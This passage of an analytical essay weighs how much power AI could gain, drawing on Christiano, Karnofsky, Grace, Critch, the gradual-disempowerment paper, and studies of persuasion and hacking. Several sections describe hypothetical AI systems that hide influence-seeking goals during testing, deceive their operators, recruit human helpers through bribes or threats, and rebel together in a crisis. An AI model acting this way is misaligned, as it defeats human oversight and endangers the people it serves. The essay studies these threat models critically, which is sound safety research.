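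In the square-root illustration, a company with 1 percent of the world's resources needs 99 times the intelligence of everyone else. If it gains control of a state with 25 percent, it needs only 3 times. Because capturing the state lowers the requirement so much, this scenario depends heavily on how much intelligence helps in politics. It also assumes that officials and soldiers would keep obeying a government that an AI company had captured.

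### Striking in a crisis

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a takeover by many AI systems that people have deployed over several years. Training favors whatever behavior scores well, and a system that sought influence could score well because good work would earn it more responsibility. Testing might not catch such a system, since it would have reason to look trustworthy during the test. Before the takeover, these systems would run useful services, earn money for their owners and give sensible advice.

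Eventually people might depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects such a mass failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems fail or turn against people, the disruption causes more to do the same, and frightened people make it worse.

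Suppose AI systems run 40 percent of the world's resources and people directly control the other 60 percent. If a disaster destroys a third of what people control, they are also left with 40 percent of the original total. If all the AI systems then turn against them, the two sides are evenly matched under both formulas, even if the AI side is no more intelligent. This scenario therefore requires only the weak version of power returns. The systems have to be good enough to get important jobs and hide their aims, but they don't have to outsmart everyone while starting with little power.

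The AI systems would have to turn against people at about the same time. If half of them stayed loyal in this example, people would have three times the rebels' resources. A crisis could serve as a shared signal, and many copies of one model might respond to it in the same way. But AI systems with different goals would have little reason to trust each other, and some might expect to do better under human control. Christiano argues that the systems' incentives would change together. This makes a joint rebellion more plausible, but it doesn't show that enough systems would take part.

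In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that these systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their own fields than any person has. People might find the world too complicated to understand and miss the warning signs. They might also discover the problem without a battle, when military leaders give an order and the machines don't carry it out. The scenario still involves force, though the essay's wording makes this easy to miss. One commenter pointed out that AI would end up controlling armed machines that people could not defeat.

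### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who spent much of his career directing money to charities for people in poor countries, argues that AI could win without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that someone builds an AI that can do anything a person could do by working remotely. Creating such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from another researcher, Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

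10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and could find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number might soon reach billions.

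The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. That is close to Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million for OpenAI's chips, and still far larger than any company's staff.

Thinking on this scale would not be enough by itself. If the AI population grew to twice the size of the world's workforce, with each copy as capable as an average worker, the AI side would still need a third of all other resources to match people under the square-root formula. This comparison may understate the AI side's strength, since Karnofsky expects the copies to have the skills of unusually well-paid professionals, and most human workers would be busy with other things. The argument still depends on how quickly the AIs could turn their work into money, weapons and territory.

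Karnofsky suggests several ways AI could turn intelligence into power. It could recruit people through bribes, threats or promises, and use them to rent buildings and servers that look like ordinary human property. It might deceive the company that runs it, using servers that are supposedly earning profits to plan a takeover. Above all, he expects people to give AI much of what it needs, because putting it to work in companies, robots and weapons is profitable. Karnofsky acknowledges that people could still shut down the largest data centers and that this would make a takeover harder, but he answers that AI would wait until enough of it was running somewhere safe.

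A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each one's AI will keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems work together against people. That is correct, but his essay assumes that they will coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of whether they would to other essays. His argument supports the conclusion that a very large population of AI systems could probably win without superintelligence if they were hostile and united. This is also the best support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI at the level of a human genius could defeat humanity. But an AI that escaped with only a few copies would be in a much weaker position than either argument suggests, at least until it could get more chips.

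### Wealth, rights and allies

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence brings as much power as these arguments suppose. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may spend a day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge and tools that many people have accumulated over thousands of years, and from a society that lets him buy their products. An AI somewhat smarter than a person would add very little to that knowledge and those tools by itself. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

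What a person gets from society also depends on money, reputation, allies and legal rights, and an AI might have none of these. Companies would probably own it and keep what it earned, and people might refuse to let it hold property or public office. Grace points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, but the extra income hardly gives them control over anyone.

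These comparisons are good evidence that a modest advantage in intelligence rarely overcomes every other disadvantage, but weaker evidence about a conflict with AI. Wages show how much intelligence helps people earn where laws protect everyone's property, not how much it could help someone willing to steal. People may also be too similar in intelligence for these comparisons to tell us much, although Grace argues that they can differ enormously in skill, as they do at chess. But no human genius has been able to make a million copies of himself or think thousands of times faster than everyone else.

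Grace's point about society also supports Karnofsky's argument. If cooperation and shared knowledge make people powerful, then a large population of AI systems that share everything they learn might become powerful too. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her objection is therefore much stronger against one slightly superhuman AI that takes over quickly than against millions of systems that already work throughout the economy, as long as those systems are on the same side.

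Grace also asks why the argument doesn't apply to corporations. A large company can do things no individual can, and it pursues profits and influence in ways that often conflict with the public interest, but people mostly keep it under control. One answer is that companies consist of people who can refuse orders, report crimes or quit. Grace anticipates this answer and replies that it should then be an explicit part of the argument about AI. Her reply is fair, and companies' reliance on such people could change as AI replaces employees.

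In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can let AI become more capable while limiting its power, for example by restricting what each system can access and monitoring what it does. They also think people will test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misunderstands its instructions will fail early.

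That is a good way to handle a system that makes obvious mistakes, but a system like those in Christiano's crisis scenario would pass every early test on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for during testing and use. Whether they are right depends on how well those tests detect deception in systems that are trying to pass them. Their proposal also assumes people will keep the restrictions in place even when rivals gain an advantage by dropping them. Because people can choose how much access AI gets, power returns depend on policy as well as on AI's abilities.

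### How persuasive is AI?

An AI without money or a body would need people to act for it, so its ability to persuade them is one of the few parts of power returns that researchers can test directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, participants moved about 9 points on average toward the view the model was arguing for. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

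Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding ten more points would take about two million times as much computing power. Returns to scale were clearly diminishing, but other improvements mattered more. Two versions of the same OpenAI model that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Choosing the most promising replies from a small open model also made it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If such methods are cheap and easy to copy, the owner of the largest model may not keep an advantage in persuasion for long.

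AI now does better than several kinds of human persuader. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On immigration, conversations with AI raised support for a policy by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison slightly favors AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and couldn't answer questions.

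Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set up a fairer contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analyzed 18,978 text conversations, and the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

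The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage in these conversations therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver and how quickly. This fits arguments based on speed and numbers better than those based on a superior understanding of people.

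Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were only 0.05 and 0.18, though with just 15 and 8 conditions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. AI mostly changed the attitudes of people who disagreed with a petition, and mostly increased signing among people who already supported it.

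These are large effects for short conversations, but signing a petition takes almost no effort. The participants were also paid, and outside an experiment many people would end the conversation. Helping an AI steal money or seize a weapon is a crime, and the experiments provide very little evidence about who would agree to do it.

An AI that can contact millions of people doesn't need to convince most of them. If it asks a million people for illegal help and one in 10,000 agrees, it gains 100 helpers, which might be enough to rent servers and open bank accounts. But if one in 100 reports the request, the authorities hear from 10,000 people. An AI that needed secrecy would have to choose its contacts carefully or hide the purpose of the work, and political persuasion experiments don't measure either skill.

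### How much power does hacking bring?

Hacking could let an AI use other people's computers without persuading anyone. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and skeptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding weaknesses in software from exploiting known ones.

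Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting weaknesses. On an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen tests, it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was smaller than seven months.

Its advantage at finding weaknesses is less clear. Among 21 major organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to organizations that used its models to secure their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found only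 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

A lead of this size is far from a decisive advantage. By Kokotajlo's comparison, seven months would be worth thirty years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress were about fifty times faster. The same ability helps defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know about it. Anthropic gave them access first, but such a head start may be short. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept from malicious actors. If so, many actors will soon have similar tools, which will make attacks more common but make it harder for one AI to dominate through hacking alone.

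How much power an AI could gain by hacking also depends on what computers control. An AI that broke into a factory's network in 2000 might have stolen its designs or stopped production, but people would still have had to operate most of the machines. If robots ran the factory, the same attack could give the AI a working factory. Hacking could therefore bring more power even if AI got no better at it, because people had connected more machines to networks. An AI that couldn't take over today starting with almost no resources might be able to in a more automated economy.

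## Losing control without being outsmarted

People could lose control to AI that is no smarter than they are. In the slower risk views, companies and governments hand work to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and later find that they can't take the work back. The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), Critch's Production Web and the idea of gradual disempowerment each describe a way this could happen. All of them seem to need only AI that matches human ability, competitive pressure, and a failure to correct institutions as they drift away from what people want. But each argument also has to explain why people can't reverse course once they see the problem, and that explanation can depend on an assumption about how much power intelligence brings.

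### How close AI is to parity

The Remote Labor Index measures one half of parity, whether AI does a job about as well as a person. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients have paid people to do, and the score is the share of projects on which evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index and reported a score of 2.5 percent for the best agent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

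AI that fails most projects can still be worth using. Suppose it costs a tenth as much as a freelancer, and a client tries it first and hires the freelancer only if it fails. If the freelancer's fee is 1 and the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a project is

0.1 + (1 − p)

At 2.5 percent this comes to 1.075, so trying the AI first wastes money. At 41.3 percent it comes to 0.687, a saving of 31 percent. If checking the AI's work costs another 0.2, the client still saves 11 percent. Competitive pressure to use AI can therefore begin well before AI matches people on the typical project.

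The index covers only self-contained remote projects. A job involves more than a series of projects, as the models' failures on Epoch AI's own office tasks showed.

Companies can use people and AI together, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still have jobs. This would require only that a person with AI outperform a person without it, not that AI match people on its own.

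Workers' share of American income has meanwhile fallen. According to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We would expect this share to fall if AI were replacing workers, but the figure doesn't show that AI caused the fall. In the 2026 survey of executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm.

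### Getting what we can measure

Christiano's argument in the first part of *What failure looks like* has five steps:

1. Some goals are easy to measure quickly and others are not. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, we can try different messages and see which ones work. To help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, we have to understand what he wants and what she would do.
2. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to reach, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works.
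3. Institutions therefore get better at reaching their targets than at serving the purpose behind them. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.
4. For a while, people notice these problems and choose better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them, so they need AI to find the corrections as well, and that AI also pursues something measurable.
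5. People can't get out. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and many people can't tell whether anything is wrong, because they really are getting richer.

AI doesn't have to be clever for the second and third steps. Suppose a bank writes many versions of a sales script. A script can raise sales by informing customers, which benefits them by the same amount, or by misleading them, which harms them by the same amount. Both effects vary at random around the bank's usual script, following bell curves, and the misleading effect varies twice as widely. If the bank tests 10 scripts and keeps the one that sells most, sales rise by 3.4 units on average and customers lose 2.1. If it tests a million, sales rise by 10.9 and customers lose 6.5. A human writer could have written any of these scripts, and AI only made it cheap to test so many.

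The result depends on how the scripts vary. If the informing effect varied twice as widely instead, customers would gain 2.1 and 6.5. Christiano's third step therefore assumes that there is more room to improve at deception than at honest service, at least in the areas that matter most.

The fourth step assumes more than parity with human intelligence. Christiano expects human reasoning to become steadily weaker than reasoning that AI has refined by trial and error, until people can no longer compete with systematic manipulation. For this to happen, AI has to be better than people at arguing or deceiving, or the economy has to become too complicated for people to follow, and that advantage has to give AI control over what society does. This is a belief about power returns, though the power belongs to many systems rather than one.

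In a comment on *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that people could use AI to improve their own reasoning. That would weaken the fourth step considerably. But good advice is hard to measure, so people might buy advice that pleases them instead. The objection is strongest where people can check the advice against results within a reasonable time.

In those comments, Christiano also called the first part of the story "misleading" about timing, because he expected AI this capable to arrive only shortly before a much larger surge. People would lose the ability to steer society, and robots might take over perhaps a year later. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, thought the stage in between was unstable. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to make better AI and undo the damage, and if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose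 nearly all control.

The story of measurable targets therefore explains how people could miss their last chance to act. It explains less well how a world could stay at human-level AI for decades and still never recover, because people would have a long time to learn from their mistakes.

### The Production Web

Critch told the story of the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions and turns out to be able to do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other, and robotic factories build whatever these companies need. Eventually, the companies form a network that can run without human input.

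At first people benefit, because goods become very cheap. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since American antitrust cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because ordinary banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against human interests, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep producing until they have used up farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines don't.

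Critch then changes the details. In the second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to full automation whichever company or job is automated first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so the group arrives no matter who is in front.

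The software in this story mainly has to be cheaper and faster than people. Critch also describes it as negotiating more creatively, but the companies could get ahead through speed and cost alone. Together, they do need to be able to do a very broad range of work, including physical work, because a network of companies that still needed human electricians would have to keep some people alive and cooperative.

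The hardest step to believe is that the companies end up serving production instead of their owners, who need food and air. Competition does not obviously force them to. Suppose two companies earn the same rate of return, but one reinvests all its earnings while the other spends 5 percent of them on people's needs. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold. Competition on price is harsher, since a company with costs 5 percent above its rivals' could lose all its customers.

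A government can remove this disadvantage by penalizing companies that spend nothing on people. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how large the penalty must be when AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If well-behaved systems give up 5 percent of their resources, the average penalty on the others must be at least 5 percent. Inspectors who catch half of the offenders must take at least 10 percent of each offender's resources, and those who catch only one in twenty must take all of them.

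These penalties are modest as long as detection works, so competition alone doesn't explain the disaster. The governments in the story also have to lose track of the companies, as in the first version, or compete with each other to attract them, as in the third. This assumption about institutions could hold at almost any level of machine intelligence.

Power returns matter again when people try to shut the companies down. In the third version, governments could do this only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival. This dependence protects the companies without requiring any intelligence, just as a city can't easily switch off its only power station. Defending the companies takes some military skill, but companies that already own most of the world's factories could win with ordinary generals. This is the weak assumption about power, and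 the companies reach that position because people buy from them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, look beyond companies to the economy, culture and the state. They make six claims:

1. These systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labor and thought.
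3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may follow the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread. A rich industry can buy political influence, for example, and use it to get richer.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

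The second and most original claim is that much of what we credit to good institutions really comes from people being needed. Governments have needed healthy taxpayers and willing soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out orders. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, but one that AI systems repeated and passed on could survive without human followers.

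For people to lose control this way, AI mostly just has to be an adequate and cheaper substitute for them. A robot soldier can remove a check on a government because it doesn't refuse orders, even if it fights no better than a human. But the argument depends on AI filling most of the roles that give people influence, including police work, administration and ordinary jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push AI into these roles. Companies that keep close human oversight may become too slow to compete. A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the chips, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but few similar rules apply to AI. If students and companies expect AI to do a job soon, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the job easier to automate.

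The result could be mild or extreme. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a case in which people may be richer than today but have less and less say in where society is going. They compare this to Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now make and share more of their traditional art than before, yet have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy is rich.

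The argument relies on stronger assumptions about intelligence when it turns to why people can't regain control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that markets may move too fast for people to take part, that laws may become too complex for them to understand, and that governments may use AI to predict protests and stop them before they start. The first possibility requires only that AI be fast, while the last requires AI to understand people better than today's police do and assumes that this knowledge leads to control.

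### AI at a tenth of the cost

A simple example shows how much depends on whether some tasks still need people. Suppose a country has 100 workers and produces goods worth 100 a year. The workers earn 60, or 0.6 each, and the owners of land, buildings and machines get the other 40. The government takes 30 percent of all income in tax. The workers' share is based on Kulveit and colleagues, who put labor's share of American output at about 60 percent for the past century, using a broader measure than the one that fell below half in 2026.

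AI now becomes able to do a worker's job just as well for 0.06 a year, a tenth of the wage, and companies can get as much of it as they want at that price. If AI can do every job, no employer will pay a person more than 0.06. Production may still grow, because companies can add AI workers wherever they have the land and machines for them.

Suppose instead that only people can do a tenth of the work that goes into each product. If production doubles to 200, this work occupies 20 people. The other 80 can earn only 0.06 competing with AI, so they will offer to do the human tasks for barely more, and wages fall almost as far as before. Companies don't need all 100 people for the human tasks until production has grown tenfold. The wage can then rise as high as 5.46, because each worker completes goods worth 10, the owners take 4 of that at the old rate, and the AI that does the other nine-tenths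 of the work costs 0.54.

| | Before AI | AI can do everything, production doubles | People needed for a tenth of the work, production doubles | People needed for a tenth of the work, production grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wage per worker | 0.6 | 0.06 | About 0.06 | Up to 5.46 |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 3% | About 3% | Up to 55% |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
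| Share of tax revenue from wages | 60% | 3% | About 3% | Up to 55% |

So tasks that only people can do won't protect wages unless the economy grows enough to employ nearly everyone in them. The example exaggerates how suddenly wages fall, because it assumes that companies always combine human and AI work in fixed proportions. But it helps explain a simulation by Kulveit and colleagues in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. If the human share of the work shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth, production has to grow a hundredfold instead of tenfold to keep everyone employed. Wages rise while growth outpaces automation and collapse once it doesn't, so rising wages wouldn't show that workers are safe.

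In both middle cases, the government has twice as much money as before but gets almost none of it from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. The comparison is a useful warning, but oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also need people as police and soldiers, so they don't show what happens when a government needs people for neither money nor force.

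Workers can also press their demands by going on strike. If AI can do all the work, a strike won't stop production. If people are still needed for a tenth of the work and production has only doubled, that work employs 20 of every 100 workers. Those 20 could stop the whole economy by striking if the other 80 weren't ready to replace them. Mohseni proves more generally that when the AI side can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI side needs the work. Workers with an indispensable skill keep their leverage only if they act together or nobody else can do the work.

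### Do the owners stay in control?

When wages are low, somebody still receives the other 97 percent of income. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that this money will go to people, because people own the companies and the AI. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies would drive those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. The human owners would also have most of the spending power, so they would keep their influence over culture.

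The critique accepts that wealth and power may become extremely concentrated, but it doubts that everyone could lose control unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't share. If AI is aligned, the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes estimate that scenarios in which all people lose power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

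This is a strong objection to inferring directly that humanity will lose power if its labor becomes worthless. But many people own little besides their ability to work, so most of them would have no protection. It may also be a catastrophe if a small group permanently controls the future, although in that case people would control other people, using AI only as a tool. How bad it would be depends on how the group treats everyone else.

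The argument needs a further step to show that the owners lose control too. Christiano suggests one in *What failure looks like*. In his scenario, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. This again assumes that AI can out-argue or deceive people, including some who can afford the best advice.

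The notes also develop a version that relies less on deception. AI doesn't have to outsmart people in this version, because they know enough to object but have talked themselves out of it. They come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down future risks, and companies stop selling more truthful AI because it makes them look bad. Each person who uses AI gains ground on other people, even though the AI spends more than 99 percent of the resources it manages on things nobody values. Humanity's total share shrinks, but anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind. The notes find this version more coherent than expected but still unlikely, because people have strong reasons to want honest AI and could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem.

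The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats this outcome as the baseline even if each AI faithfully serves its user, because people will keep voluntarily giving AI more power. But he assumes that AI becomes superintelligent, so his forecast does little to support the claim that parity is enough.

Governments could redistribute the owners' income. One proposal is to tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without new payments from the state each year. Kulveit and colleagues object to redistribution in general because it makes people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The investment plan reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, since a government that can require people to save can also change the rules or take the savings.

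### Will AI still need people?

According to a well-known economic argument, people can keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can do research worth $1,000 an hour or cook meals worth $50 an hour, and a person can cook meals worth $20 an hour. The AI's owner would lose $950 for every hour it cooked instead of doing research, so the owner does better to hire a cook. Economists call this comparative advantage. According to Mohseni, Noah Smith used it to argue that most people could still have good jobs, because the total amount of AI is limited.

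The argument depends on that limit. In the simple economy above, companies could get as much AI as they wanted at a fixed price, so they never had to choose between using it for research and using it for cooking, and wages fell to the price of AI. If chips or electricity stay scarce, the price of AI rises and people remain worth hiring. Smith noted an exception, which is that if companies can turn energy into computing power, they might profit from taking the energy people need to live.

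Mohseni asks whether being useful is enough to keep people as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI side could produce without human help, and x the share of the world's resources that people need to be as well off as before. If the AI side cares nothing for people, trade can keep them that well off only if

x < 1 − θ

because the AI side will never give up more than human help adds. In Mohseni's worked version, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of them. Trade could then protect people until AI could produce 90 percent of its full output without them. But they might get less than this limit allows. A side with much more bargaining power would pay only what it takes to keep people working.

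The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. A mediocre AI that needs nothing from people threatens their position more than a brilliant one that still needs them to run the power grid. This supports the claim that people can lose their place without being outsmarted. But the model treats the AI as a party with its own interests. If AI remains a tool, the other party is its owners, and the formula describes what they would lose by ignoring everyone else.

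The other possible protection is that a much richer world could support people with a very small share of its wealth. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheaper to support, but replies that an AI that doesn't care about them would still have no reason to support them. Tractors made American farms far more productive, yet the country lost most of its horses and mules once people no longer needed them. The reply holds only for an AI that doesn't care about people at all and always has a use for more resources. An AI that cared about people even slightly, or that soon had everything it wanted, might well leave them enough.

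### Would people stop it?

All of this takes years, so people would have time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the resistance it would provoke. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect to lose their jobs and influence could organize, pass laws or start a major conflict long before AI could replace them.

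Jedlička is right that resistance is likely, and a scenario that leaves it out is incomplete. But conflict doesn't always slow a technology down, since governments at war often automate faster. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies profiting from AI will use their money to change laws and public opinion, so people who resist in one area will face pressure from others. That explains why resistance is hard, but doesn't show that it will fail.

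People may also keep their formal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a kind of corporation for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to matter less once politicians rely on AI to write the laws and tell them what the laws mean. Drexler's argument that leaders will keep making strategic decisions has the same weakness. Still, elections would become meaningless only if AI advised nearly all politicians badly and in similar ways.

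The strongest case for optimism is that few people have to agree. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that a handful of states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with each other repeatedly, and that AI could help them negotiate. Because the danger grows slowly, they would also understand it better as it developed. But the notes observe that each country would have to check the other's AI before trusting its promises, and neither may want to reveal its data and code.

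Christiano argues that a state that slows its adoption of AI falls behind. Suppose one country limits AI and grows by 2 percent a year, while an equally large rival automates everything and grows by 20 percent. After ten years, the rival's economy is about five times as large, so the rival can pay for a much larger army, even though its AI may be no smarter than the workers it replaced. The rival's power comes from its output, and the AI's intelligence matters only because there is enough of it to raise that output so much. The argument also requires that the rival would use its army, or that the first country fears it would, and that the two can't agree to slow down together.

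Even without an agreement, people could threaten to damage data centers or cut off their power. Mohseni adds this leverage to the model as the loss people can inflict, measured as a share of what the AI side can produce. If AI no longer needs people at all, they are safe only if that share is larger than x, the share of resources they need. If x is a tenth, people who could destroy 20 units of output would be safe when AI produced 100, but not when it produced 1,000. AI's capability does matter here, because the same threat puts a smaller share of its output at risk as it produces more.

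Mohseni concludes that people should seek binding commitments while they can still halt the move to AI that doesn't need people. This would be difficult because AI would still be making many people richer at that stage, and the evidence that people need such commitments would be at its weakest.

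## Whether one view of intelligence explains the whole cluster of beliefs

Someone who expects one AI to take over the world usually believes that AI will improve itself quickly, that its abilities will carry over to every important field, and that superior intelligence will bring it power. None of these beliefs implies the others, yet they often go together. This may be because people who hold them share a more basic view, for example that thinking is the main limit on what anyone can achieve.

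That view would be a common cause of the beliefs if people who accept one belief were more likely than average to accept another, and if this correlation nearly disappeared among people with the same view of intelligence. For example, umbrella sales and traffic jams rise together because rain causes both. Among rainy days, those with unusually high umbrella sales are no more likely to have traffic jams.

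Beliefs can also be correlated for other reasons. One may imply another, since anyone who thinks a single AI will seize control must also think it will have a large enough lead to do so. Two arguments may share a premise. If training tends to give AI the wrong goals, both MIRI's argument and Christiano's get stronger, regardless of how much intelligence can achieve. People may have learned several beliefs from the same book or the same friends. Or they may generally expect the worst, in which case they should also give high estimates for deaths from pandemics and nuclear war. In all these cases, the beliefs would stay correlated even among people who agreed about intelligence.

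### Five premises at 60 percent

Suppose an argument for catastrophe needs five premises, and we think each is 60 percent likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.6^5 = 0.078, or 7.8 percent

Now suppose that each premise is 90 percent likely if a certain view of intelligence is correct and 30 percent likely if it isn't, and that we give the view a 50 percent chance. Each premise is still 60 percent likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is

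0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 = 0.296, or about 30 percent

The difference arises because each premise that turns out to be true makes the view more likely, which makes the next premise more likely.

| | If independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| First premise is true | 60% | 60% |
| Second, if the first is true | 60% | 75% |
| Third, if the first two are true | 60% | 84% |
| Fourth, if the first three are true | 60% | 88% |
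| Fifth, if the first four are true | 60% | 89% |
| All five are true | 7.8% | 30% |

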